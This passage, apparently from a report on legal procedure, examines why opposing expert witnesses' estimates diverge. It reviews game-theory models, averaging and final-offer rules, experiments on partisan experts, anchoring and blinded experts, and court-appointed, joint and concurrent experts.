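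Froeb and colleagues also let the experts choose how much scatter to expect in the data. An expert whose best estimate fits the evidence poorly can make it look more plausible by claiming that such measurements vary a lot. An expert who gives a wide range may therefore be honestly uncertain, or may be protecting an estimate that would look implausible with a narrower range.

### When competition brings out the truth

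The models so far take the evidence as given. Froeb and colleagues cite an older literature on how courts obtain evidence, including Milgrom and Roberts (1986), Shin (1998) and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999). They report that competition between the parties plays a crucial role in all of this work.

The basic argument applies when parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose ten documents bear on the size of a leak from a factory, six suggesting a large leak and four a small one. If the claimant and the factory both have all ten, the claimant produces the six, the factory produces the four, and the referee sees everything, even though neither side intended to be candid. According to Vaccari (2023), a decision-maker can rely on interested parties in this way only if they are well informed and would lose more than they gained by misreporting.

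A sceptical referee may not need two parties. If she knows that the factory has records of the leak and it withholds them, she can assume the leak was as large as possible, so any factory that leaked less will want to produce the records. Competition between parties helps a less shrewd referee, because the other side will point out what is missing. But it can't help if only one side has the damaging documents and the referee doesn't know they exist. This happened in Garlock's asbestos settlements, where claimants left out most of their exposures to other companies' products.

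Often the referee can't tell whether a party is silent because it is hiding something or because it has nothing. She can still learn from silence if she knows which side would normally have the evidence. Suppose a leak is equally likely to be large or small. If it is large, the claimant will have proof 90% of the time, and if it is small, the factory will have proof 30% of the time. When neither side produces proof, the referee should find that the leak was small. She will then be right about every small leak and 90% of large ones, or 95% overall. A neutral investigator who had a 60% chance of finding proof, whatever the size of the leak, and guessed when he found none would be right 80% of the time.

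This advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed side, which is also central to Shin's case for adversarial procedure. If both parties had a 60% chance of having proof, they would do no better than the investigator. Courts usually put the burden on the party bringing the claim, even though that party may know less. The International Court of Justice departed from this when it required Uganda, which had occupied Ituri, to show that particular damage there was not its fault.

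Dewatripont and Tirole argue that paying one investigator a bonus for changing the referee's mind won't get him to look for evidence on both sides of a question. Suppose searching one side takes a week and succeeds half the time, and the referee changes her mind only if she gets evidence for one side and none for the other. If a neutral investigator searches one side, his chance of a bonus is 50%. If he searches both, his chance is still 50%, because he earns nothing when he finds evidence on both sides. He therefore has no financial reason to work the second week.

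Two advocates will both search if each gets a bonus only when the referee moves in their own client's direction. A quarter of the time, a given advocate finds something and the rival finds nothing, so a bonus slightly above four weeks' pay is enough to make each of them search. The two bonuses together cost about two weeks' pay on average, the same as the cost of the advocates' labor.

The example assumes that the referee can pay only for results. If she can pay an investigator by the week and check that he did the work, she can get both searches without hiring advocates. The argument for rival experts is therefore strongest where diligence is hard to observe. The argument also requires that both sides can afford to search. If one side can't, the referee may wrongly conclude that its position lacks evidence.

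Laboratory experiments have tested parts of this theory. Boudreau and McCubbins found that competing experts told the truth more often than game theory predicts (*Nothing But the Truth*), but also that competing testimony alone didn't bring unsophisticated jurors up to the level of sophisticated ones (*Competition in the Courtroom*).

### The case for averaging, and its limits

If two experts make independent errors and neither favors a client, averaging their estimates is statistically sound because the errors partly cancel. The typical error of the average is about 29% smaller than that of one expert, but only 13% smaller if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example because they used the same data.

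Averaging two experts' estimates cancels their biases only if the biases are equal and opposite. If one expert is 40 too high and the other is 10 too low, the midpoint is 15 too high, and hearing more experts with the same biases won't help. When opposed biases are unequal, the midpoint is still closer to the truth than either expert's estimate as long as the larger bias is less than three times the smaller.

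Even in this example, where the larger bias is four times the smaller, a referee who tries to pick the better expert must be right more than five times in six to beat the midpoint on average. Her error is 10 when she picks correctly and 40 when she doesn't, while the midpoint's error is 15.

The experts' biases are likely to be unequal, partly because the parties don't search equally hard for a helpful expert. Suppose experts' honest opinions center on the true value of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If the seller interviews ten experts and the buyer two, and each hires the most favorable, the midpoint of the two estimates will be about 10 too high on average. Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* discusses Jonah Gelbach's idea of making parties disclose how many experts they consulted. A referee who knew these numbers, and roughly how much experts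 disagree, could subtract each estimate's expected bias before averaging.

These calculations treat the experts' figures as fixed. But experts will give different figures if they know the referee averages them, and the best-known proposals for reform are meant to address this.

### Sharfman's rule

Sharfman wants to keep averaging but make extreme figures useless. He took the idea from business contracts. When Merck and Schering-Plough set up a joint venture, they agreed on a formula for valuing it if one ever bought the other out. Sharfman proposed a similar rule for civil disputes over at least $5,000, which would apply if any party asked for it and the parties had not agreed on another method:

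1. Each party proposes a value, and the court admits the proposals that credible evidence supports.
2. The court averages the plaintiffs' figures, averages the defendants' figures, and takes the midpoint of the two averages. The midpoint is the value if it is less than 12% above the lowest admitted figure and the highest is less than 12% above the midpoint.
3. Otherwise the parties appoint a neutral expert at shared expense. If they can't agree on one, the court chooses.
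4. If the neutral expert's figure is outside the range of the parties' figures, the value is the average of the neutral figure and the party figure closest to it.
5. If it is inside the range, the value is the average of up to three numbers: the neutral figure, the plaintiffs' average unless it is more than 30% higher than the neutral figure, and the defendants' average unless it is more than 30% lower.

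The judge could depart from the result only to prevent "a gross miscarriage of justice". Sharfman doubts that this would ever happen.

Suppose both parties know that the neutral expert will say 100. Sharfman shows that the plaintiff should then propose 130 and the defendant 70, the most extreme figures the rule allows. The award is the average of the three figures, which is 100. A plaintiff who honestly proposed 100 would get 90, so honesty would still lose the plaintiff money, but less than under plain averaging, where the award would be 85.

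In this equilibrium the parties' experts add nothing, since the award is the neutral expert's figure. The parties must also pay for the neutral expert, because 130 and 70 are much too far apart for the 12% test. This weakens Sharfman's claim that his rule would be cheaper than Posner's proposal that judges appoint neutral experts more often.

Sharfman replies that parties who can't predict the neutral figure will be more cautious, perhaps enough to make a neutral expert unnecessary. A calculation supports the first part. If the neutral figure is equally likely to be anything from 90 to 110, the plaintiff's best proposal falls to 117 and the defendant's rises to 77. The gap shrinks from 60 to 40, which is still too wide to make the neutral expert unnecessary. But the parties' figures now greatly reduce the effect of an error by the neutral expert, since the award rises only from about 95 to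 101 as the neutral figure rises from 90 to 110.

Another problem with the 30% limit is that a small change in the neutral estimate can cause a large change in the result. In the Deepwater Horizon case, if a neutral expert had estimated 4.65 million barrels, the rule would have averaged this with BP's 3.26 million and the government's 5.0 million to get 4.30 million. If the expert had estimated 4.67 million, BP's figure would have been just over 30% too low and therefore excluded, and the result would have been 4.84 million. That difference of 20,000 barrels in the neutral estimate would have raised BP's maximum penalty by about $2.3 billion.

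Another contract that Sharfman describes avoids most of this. If the appraisals of Verizon Wireless commissioned by its two owners were more than 10% apart, a third appraiser would value the company, and the result would be the average of the third figure and whichever of the first two was closer to it. Since the owners can't influence the third figure, they face the same choice as under a final-offer rule and should propose the same figures as they would there. But the result is only halfway between the third appraiser's figure and the winning one, so the losing owner loses less than under a final-offer rule.

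### Casey and Simon-Kerr's alternative

Casey and Simon-Kerr would instead have the judge choose one expert's method and let that expert rerun it with any corrected inputs. A judge who believes neither expert can ask for better evidence before resorting to the burden of proof. Casey and Simon-Kerr compare the incentives to those of final-offer arbitration. A party that risks losing everything will look for an expert with better credentials and a more defensible method, and the other side will have to do the same.

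This would have been an improvement in the oil spill case. Barbier could have told BP's expert, Blunt, to repeat his calculation with a higher value for the rock's compressibility and a matching estimate of the connected oil. The court would then have had a number between the parties' figures and a reason for using it.

In the final-offer model, the experts' figures narrow around what the parties think the judge will accept, and only if she is predictable. The model therefore doesn't support Casey and Simon-Kerr's expectation that the figures will narrow around the accurate value. The two values will be close if the judge is good at recognizing sound methods. Otherwise, choosing one side's method leaves the outcome partly to chance.

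That matters for another of their arguments, that unpredictable valuations reward weak claims. Suppose a bankrupt company is worth 100 and owes its senior creditor 100, so the junior creditor should get nothing. If the judge's valuation is equally likely to be 75 or 125, as under the final-offer rule above, the junior creditor gets 12.5 on average. If she instead announced her own figure, with a standard deviation of 20 around 100, the junior creditor would get about 8 on average. Their rule is less harsh than a final-offer rule because the judge can correct inputs, but the more often she accepts a whole model unchanged, the more this objection applies.

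The burden of proof also gives the two sides different incentives. A claimant whose expert fails may get nothing, so the claimant has a strong reason to offer a moderate estimate. The defendant may do better by attacking the claimant's expert than by offering a reasonable figure, because the defendant pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Casey and Simon-Kerr mention both options, but their argument for convergence works best if the defendant offers a reasonable figure.

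This reflects a disagreement about what the judge is looking for. Sharfman writes that legal valuation is a choice among many plausible values, not a search for a single correct one. If so, a predictable formula is as good a way to choose as any, and cheaper than most. Casey and Simon-Kerr think there is a fact to find, which is the value that the relevant community puts on the asset. In their view, a painting is worth what the highest bidder would pay, even if nobody holds an auction.

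Sharfman's view is reasonable for cases like a patent licence, where a willing buyer and seller might have agreed on any of several prices. It doesn't fit the oil spill, because a definite number of barrels left the well. When a quantity has one true value like this, a referee who can follow the experts' methods should probably do as Casey and Simon-Kerr suggest. A referee who can't follow them is likely to make smaller errors by averaging the estimates, as long as someone other than the parties supplies one of them.

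## Experiments on hired experts, paid auditors and the people who judge between them

Economic models can explain why an expert might slant an estimate, but not how much real experts do. Past rulings can't settle this either, because they rarely show whether an expert slanted an estimate or sincerely believed it. Experimenters can separate the two by choosing who works for whom. They can also show the same case to many judges or mock jurors and change only the numbers that the parties propose.

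### The same files for different clients

In some American states, a court can keep a "sexually violent predator" in custody after his prison sentence ends if it thinks he is likely to offend again. Both sides hire psychologists or psychiatrists to assess the risk. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether such experts favor the side that hires them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced evaluators a two-day workshop on the tests used in these cases, and in exchange the evaluators agreed to do some paid consulting.

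A total of 108 evaluators reviewed the same files on four real offenders and scored each offender on two standard risk scales. The researchers led some evaluators to believe that the defense had hired them and others that the prosecution had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen evaluator from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the defense group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

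The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two scales. This makes sense, because an expert has more room to favor one side when judging a man's character than when counting his earlier convictions. This is a concern for company valuations and oil estimates, which depend on many judgment calls.

Because the researchers decided who worked for which side, the bias toward the client must have arisen after hiring rather than from lawyers' choice of experts. The difference is an average, so it doesn't show that every evaluator favored their client. Comparing two groups also can't show whether one side's experts moved further from the truth than the other's. The experiment may understate the problem. These evaluators did one consulting job, whereas an expert in a big lawsuit may work with the client's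 lawyers for months and hope to be hired again.

### Many analysts and no client

Experts can also disagree widely when none of them has a client. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Each team chose its own methods and reported its answer as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players.

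The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The results differed partly because each team had to decide which other facts to adjust for, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations. Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' earlier beliefs, nor their expertise, nor the quality of their work (as rated by other researchers) readily explained the spread.

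Suppose some players sued a league for discrimination, and each side could consult all 29 teams before hiring one. The players would hire the team that found an odds ratio of 2.93, and the league would hire the team that found 0.89, though neither team would have slanted its analysis. A judge who took the midpoint would find an odds ratio of 1.91, which means that darker skin nearly doubles the odds of a red card, although the median team put the increase at 31%. This repeats Bernstein's example of the $450,000 award with real estimates. Cross-examination might help, because extreme estimates are often imprecise, and a lawyer could ask each expert for the margin of error.

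The project measured honest disagreement, but it was not strictly an experiment. The researchers didn't assign some teams to clients and leave others without, so it offers no comparison with partisan disagreement. Nobody knows the true odds ratio. The teams also disagreed this much while using the same data, whereas opposing experts in court often choose different data too.

### Auditors whom the plant could not choose

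Neither of these studies had a correct answer to compare the experts with. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could get one, or something close to it, by going back to the factory and measuring again.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Under the rules, an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to work, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors, plants and the board all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so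 many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the pollution board and took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
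3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at some plants that had stayed under the old rules. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the false readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking unusually clean.

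| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%, and reduced the average understatement of pollution by about 70%. Some false reporting continued, as the particle readings show.

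In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new ones. This suggests that the better terms did not simply attract more honest auditors, and that expert bias is not mostly a matter of character.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than plants under the old rules, mostly because they polluted water less. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the board keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings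 lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors, because Duflo and colleagues made four changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules just as the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated at a plant under the old rules also became more accurate at such plants, which suggests that checking matters too. The changes probably depend on each other, since auditors paid from a central fund would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them.

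No opposing expert examined the Gujarat auditors' reports, so an auditor could invent a number and expect not to be caught. In court, the opposing side would have a strong incentive to notice an invented number. The experiment is therefore better evidence about systems where one interested party commissions the only measurement than about trials with an expert on each side.

### Numbers that pull the award

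The experts' figures matter only through their effect on the referee. The main worry is **anchoring**, people's tendency to shift their own estimates toward a number they have just considered. In an example from the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, an estimate of $150 seems too small to people who have just considered whether the average textbook costs more than $7,000.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested anchoring on American federal judges in a study published in 2001. The judges read about a lawsuit and said how much compensation they would award. Some also had to rule on a motion to dismiss, which argued that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of case in federal court. The motion had no merit, since the plaintiff had clearly lost more than that. According to figures quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, the 50 judges who ruled on the motion awarded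 $882,000 on average, and the 66 who never saw it awarded $1.25 million. Considering the irrelevant $75,000 figure seems to have lowered the average award by 29%.

Later work supports the general finding, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), combined 29 experiments with 8,549 participants. In experiments that compared people who saw a number with people who didn't, the number moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations. In experiments without such a comparison group, the difference was 0.91. We should expect a larger difference if those experiments compared a high number with a low one, because both numbers would contribute. They also found signs that researchers had published successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so the true effects may be smaller. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*,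 a much larger analysis not limited to law, put the difference between high and low numbers at 0.83 standard deviations. The effect remained large after a correction for unpublished results.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, reported that even a street address influenced the decisions of 563 judges. This is surprising, because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weak or no effects from numbers that people happen to see. The address result should be replicated before anyone relies on it, but it matters little for disputes between experts, because the referee has to consider the experts' figures.

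It is harder to say that the referee is making a mistake when the parties commission the estimates. A plaintiff who demands more may have suffered more, so a juror who knows little else might reasonably treat the demand as evidence. But Bystranowski and colleagues describe experiments in which a higher demand increased the award without changing how badly hurt the jurors thought the plaintiff was. If the jurors had treated the demand as evidence, their view of the injury should have changed.

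An absurdly high demand can help a plaintiff, although some lawyers expect it to backfire. Researchers tested this with mock jurors and a shortened medical malpractice trial, in which the plaintiff asked for either $250,000 or $5 million for pain and suffering. The defense proposed $50,000, ignored the demand or attacked it as outrageous. The higher demand made jurors slightly less likely to find the doctor liable, but it increased the awards so much that the plaintiff still gained on average. None of the three replies effectively countered the $5 million demand, but proposing $50,000 at least did no harm. It didn't make jurors more likely to find the doctor liable, although defense lawyers often fear that jurors will hear a low counteroffer as an admission of guilt.

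So a party can gain by exaggerating even if the referee doesn't intend to average the estimates, which strengthens the incentive in the economic models. Judges like Fullam, who said he had largely set aside the extreme estimates of Owens Corning's liability, may still have been influenced by them.

Most of these experiments used one proposed number, but a referee normally hears at least two. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students the file of a manslaughter case and asked them to choose a prison sentence. Each student read one of three pairs of demands from the prosecution and the defense. For each pair, half the groups read the prosecution's demand first and half read the defense's first.

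| Prosecution's demand | Defense's demand | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 90 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 114 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 90 months |

Both demands influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference. Judging by their individual answers, some students probably followed the prosecution's number and others the defense's, rather than all splitting the difference. The average of such a group can fall near the midpoint even though few people chose it. Trujillo's bankruptcy judges produced a similar pattern. If individual referees behave like these students, a party can't count on its own extreme claim to cancel the other side's, because the claims may cancel on average across judges but only one judge decides each case.

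Imhoff and Nickolaus also avoided a common weakness of anchoring experiments. Researchers often first ask people whether the right answer is above or below a certain number, and the anchoring effect can vanish without that question. The students in this study, like real judges, didn't have to answer it.

Criminal sentences and awards for pain have no true value, so a referee can't be wrong about them in the way that a judge can be wrong about barrels of oil. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite other experiments in which suggested numbers also swayed estate agents valuing houses and dealers valuing used cars, so anchoring isn't confined to matters of taste. Still, an expert's figure could have a weaker or stronger effect in a long trial, with weeks of evidence on how the expert got it, than in a short exercise.

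Proposed numbers can also be useful. *From Meaning to Money* reports that meaningful numbers helped mock jurors choose awards that matched their own sense of how much a plaintiff had suffered. People may know that an injury was severe without knowing whether "severe" means $100,000 or $1 million. In *Time is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017), plaintiffs' lawyers justified their requests as a sum for each day of suffering. This didn't increase the awards, as many courts fear it will, but it made the plaintiffs more likely to win, perhaps because it explained where a large number had come from. A referee who refused to hear any numbers from the parties would avoid the distortion but also lose this kind of help.

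### Experts who don't know who hired them

If experts lean toward their clients, one remedy is to hide the client's identity. Christopher Robertson, a law professor, has proposed **blinded experts**. A party that wants an opinion goes to an intermediary, who picks a qualified expert and pays for a review of the case without revealing which side asked. If the opinion helps the party, it can call the expert as a witness, and the expert can truthfully tell the jury about the blinding. If it doesn't, the party can drop the expert. According to the Expert Institute's *"Blinding" Expert Witnesses*, the other side would not see the dropped expert's report, but the party would have to disclose how many blinded experts it had consulted.

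Robertson thinks parties would choose blinded experts without a judge ordering it, because jurors would trust them more. Robertson and Yokum tested this in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012), in which 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged malpractice trial. Each side had a medical expert testify. The researchers randomly varied whether the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blinded. Some jurors also heard the judge explain what blinding meant.

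Jurors found the blinded experts more credible, whichever side they testified for. Having a blinded expert doubled a party's odds of a favorable verdict, which would raise an even chance of winning to 67%, or lower it to 33% if the other side had the blinded expert. Blinded experts also changed damages by more than $100,000.

The effect on damages probably arose because jurors were hedging. In an ordinary civil trial, jurors should decide whether the doctor was at fault and, if so, award the full loss. But jurors who were unsure about fault seem to have reduced the award as a compromise, and a blinded expert for the plaintiff made them surer. A compromise figure can therefore reflect doubt about something other than the quantity being estimated.

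*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, a follow-up, found that blinded experts also had a substantial effect when mock jurors deliberated together in a civil case, though the jurors considered other facts and their own values too. In a criminal case, a blinded expert for the defense made a not-guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded expert for the prosecution didn't help that side in the same way. Jurors may already regard the prosecution's experts as fairly neutral, in which case blinding would add little.

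These experiments measured how persuasive the experts were, not how accurate. They show that mock jurors discount an expert who knows the client, and Murrie and colleagues' results suggest that some discount is right. But jurors might trust a blinded expert too much, because blinding stops the expert from leaning toward the client but doesn't stop the client from shopping for a helpful opinion. Suppose only one expert in five would say that the doctor was at fault. A plaintiff who consults one blinded expert has a 20% chance of a helpful opinion, but a plaintiff who consults five has a 67% chance of getting at least one. If the jury hears only from the helpful expert, it will mistake a minority opinion for an unbiased one.

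The rule about disclosing the number of experts is therefore essential. A jury that learns that the plaintiff asked five experts and called one can guess what the others thought. A party could still get around the rule by first testing its case on ordinary consultants to learn which questions and kinds of specialist produce the answer it wants. The expert might also guess who is asking from the wording of the question or the choice of files. In Robertson and Yokum's trial, at most one expert was blinded, so part of the advantage came from the contrast with an ordinary expert. If both sides used blinded experts, neither would have that advantage, although the jury might still get better testimony.

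### Which part of the gap each experiment explains

| Experiment | What differed | Effect | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | Which side the expert believed was the client | Up to 0.85 standard deviations | Pull toward the client after hiring |
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Each team's choice of method | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93 | Honest disagreement |
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | The audit arrangement as a whole |
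| Guthrie and colleagues | Whether the judge considered $75,000 | Awards 29% lower | Pull of an irrelevant number on the referee |
| Imhoff and Nickolaus | Both sides' demands, and their order | Both demands mattered, order didn't | Pull of opposing numbers on the referee |
| Robertson and Yokum | Whether an expert knew the client | Odds of winning doubled or halved | The referee's distrust of hired experts |

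We can't rank these effects by size, even though two of them are measured in standard deviations. The Gujarat study uses the standard deviation of pollution readings and Murrie and colleagues' study uses that of evaluators' scores, so an effect of 0.2 in the first could be more serious than one of 0.8 in the second.

But Murrie and colleagues' result is in roughly the same unit as the earlier calculation about lawyers who shop for experts. Even if each side interviews only two experts and hires the more helpful one, the hired experts' estimates will be about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, which is more than the largest allegiance effect Murrie and colleagues found. Selection may therefore account for more of the gap than the experts' own bias, and if so, blinding without disclosure would leave most of the gap in place.

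That comparison is somewhat uncertain because the figures for selection come from arithmetic, not from observing lawyers. Lawyers don't always learn an expert's estimate before hiring, and good experts in a narrow field may be too few or too expensive to interview in large numbers. None of the six studies measured selection directly. A researcher could do so by asking a panel of experts for private estimates, letting lawyers for each side interview and hire from the panel, and comparing the estimates of the experts they hired with those of the rest.

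## The record of neutral experts, joint testimony and final-offer rules

If lawyers' choice of experts causes much of the gap between estimates, an obvious remedy is to let someone else choose. American judges can appoint an expert, and English judges can make both sides share one. Australian tribunals let the parties choose but have the opposing experts testify together. American doctors and health insurers take their payment disputes to arbitrators who must pick one side's offer. Most of the evidence on these procedures concerns how often people used them and whether they liked them, with much less on whether the answers were right.

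### Experts whom the judge appoints

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert, whom each party may cross-examine. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993), of the federal courts' research agency, the Federal Judicial Center, tried to find out why judges so seldom do this. Cecil later told CancerNetwork, in *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, that when they began in 1990, they found far more articles calling for such experts than actual appointments.

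Cecil and Willging wrote to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so just once. Cecil and Willging estimated that these judges had made about 225 appointments in total. That equals about 2.4% of the 9,263 civil cases that federal courts finished during or after a trial in a single year around that time.

The judges didn't dislike the idea. Of those who answered the question, 87% thought an appointed expert could help in at least some kinds of case. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were nevertheless so rare, and the judges could give more than one reason:

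| Reason | Judges |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty of finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty of getting the expert paid | 14 |
| Judges notice the need too late | 13 |
| Judges don't know the procedure | 11 |

The parties seldom help a judge notice in time that a case needs a neutral expert. The judge was the first to suggest appointing one in 54 of the 61 cases for which Cecil and Willging had an answer.

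When judges did appoint an expert, the result agreed with the expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases, and only two judges reported a clearly different result. One judge explained his reluctance to appoint experts by saying, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case."

The 51 cases may overstate the experts' influence, because Cecil and Willging asked only whether the outcome was consistent with the advice. In 21 of them, the judge added that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the main one. Judges also tended to appoint experts when they could not trust anything the parties' own experts had told them, and almost any competent witness would then carry a lot of weight. Cecil and Willging were also cautious because mock jurors had given a court-appointed expert no more weight than a party's expert, though later mock jurors did trust blinded experts more.

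High agreement with the expert doesn't show that the expert was right. In one case, though, a court-appointed expert recommended tests that settled the dispute. Opponents of a planned school for disabled children said that the site lay on an earthquake fault, and distinguished experts on the two sides disagreed. The judge could have ruled against the opponents for failing to prove their claim, but he thought this unfair because the other side had refused them access for tests they might have needed. He reopened the case after the trial and appointed the expert. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let the building go ahead. Testing seems more useful than a third opinion would have been, but it works only if there is still something to measure, and the International Court of Justice's experts could not go back and count wartime deaths.

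The possibility of an appointment can also moderate the parties' experts. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert only once said they had also used the threat of an appointment to encourage a settlement. Another judge, who had never appointed one, found that when he raised the subject, the lawyers either settled or toned down their experts' positions. The count of 225 appointments doesn't include these cases. But appointing neutral experts doesn't seem to have become common since. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, called the procedure "rarely employed" after serving as Posner's neutral expert on damages in a patent case.

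### One expert for both sides

In English courts, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35* says that only one expert should deal with a matter where possible. *Part 35 Experts and Assessors* (2017), the rules it supplements, lets a court order the parties to use a **single joint expert**, whom both sides instruct, instead of their own experts. This saves money, and neither side can search for an expert with a helpful opinion or expect the joint expert to favor it.

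The main objection to a joint expert is that nobody may notice if the expert is wrong. Suppose honest estimates follow a bell curve around the true value. An expert picked at random will typically be off by one standard deviation. If each side interviews five experts and hires the one whose estimate helps it most, the midpoint of the two hired experts' estimates will typically be off by about half as much. This is because the two searches draw on ten opinions and their slants tend to cancel. Even if one side interviews ten experts and the other two, the midpoint will typically be off by about 0.7 standard deviations.

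This calculation favors hired experts because it assumes that they don't exaggerate, that their errors are independent and that opinion is equally spread out on both sides of the truth. In Bernstein's example, where opinion was lopsided, a joint expert would probably have done better than the midpoint. But two conflicting estimates at least show the judge that the answer is uncertain, which a single estimate doesn't.

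Defenders of the joint expert reply that the parties can still ask questions. Exchange Chambers' *Civil Procedure Rules* explains that they may do so in writing, and that the answers become part of the expert's report. But in one case an expert had deliberately given no opinion on how long the claimant would live, and the court did not let the defendant use written questions to get one. The parties may also be unable to cross-examine the expert. A leading manual on English procedure suggested that both sides could do so with "a degree of restraint", but a ruling reported by the legal publisher i-law said that this should not be the general practice.

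Questioning an expert also helps only if the lawyers know what to ask. Of the twenty American judges who described an appointed expert's testimony, at least fifteen said that a party had cross-examined the expert, but none suggested that the questions had troubled the expert. The experts may have been right, but a lawyer without an expert of her own might have missed an unsuitable rock sample or a badly chosen discount rate.

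English courts have therefore sometimes allowed a second expert. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), a car had hit a seven-year-old boy, and the parties agreed on one occupational therapist to report on the care he would need for the rest of his life. One side was unhappy with her report, for reasons that the Litigation Letter's *Instructing Second Expert* describes as "not fanciful". The trial judge refused to allow a second expert and suggested written questions instead, but the Court of Appeal held that he was wrong. Mosby, in *The Single Joint Expert and Lord Woolf's staggered approach*, describes a later case in which an appeal judge also overturned a refusal, because it had come before the court had the evidence it needed to decide.

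Courts also don't have to use a joint expert. In a medical negligence case, a judge wanted one vascular surgeon to say what had caused the injury, although neither side liked the idea. According to isurv's *Oxley v Penwarden*, the Court of Appeal said there is no presumption in favor of a joint expert. If surgeons belong to rival schools of thought, whoever picks the surgeon largely decides the case. A joint expert is easier to justify when the sum is small and most specialists would give similar answers, but in such cases opposing experts' estimates should be fairly close anyway.

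### Experts who testify together

Australian tribunals often keep both experts but change how they give evidence. Before the hearing, the experts meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on and what they dispute. At the hearing, they sit together and go through the disputed points one at a time. Both can answer the same question, comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. The judge and lawyers also ask questions. Lawyers call this **concurrent evidence**, or "hot-tubbing".

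The joint statement could be especially useful to a judge who has to decide on a number. In the oil spill case, it could have recorded that the experts agreed on how much oil responders had collected but disagreed on the rock's compressibility, along with how many barrels that disagreement added to the gap between their estimates. Barbier could then have resolved the disputes one by one.

Downes (2004), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal*, hoped that the procedure would also take experts out of the "camp" of the party that called them. He was then president of the tribunal, which reviewed Australian government decisions. The tribunal studied 48 cases in which it had used concurrent evidence and published the results in November 2005. According to a paper from the tribunal, its members were satisfied with the procedure in almost all of these cases. Most said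 it improved the evidence and made the experts' views easier to compare. In most cases it shortened the hearing or made no difference to its length, although individual experts tended to testify for longer, which can cost the parties more. Most of the experts and the parties' representatives were also satisfied.

These are good reasons to use the procedure, but they don't show that it makes findings more accurate. The members judged the quality of the evidence without knowing the right answers. When two experts explain their disagreement clearly, a judge may feel more confident and still believe the wrong expert. Experts may also like the procedure because it is more pleasant than hostile cross-examination. One expert who testified this way in Western Australia felt valued even though the tribunal might not have accepted their opinion.

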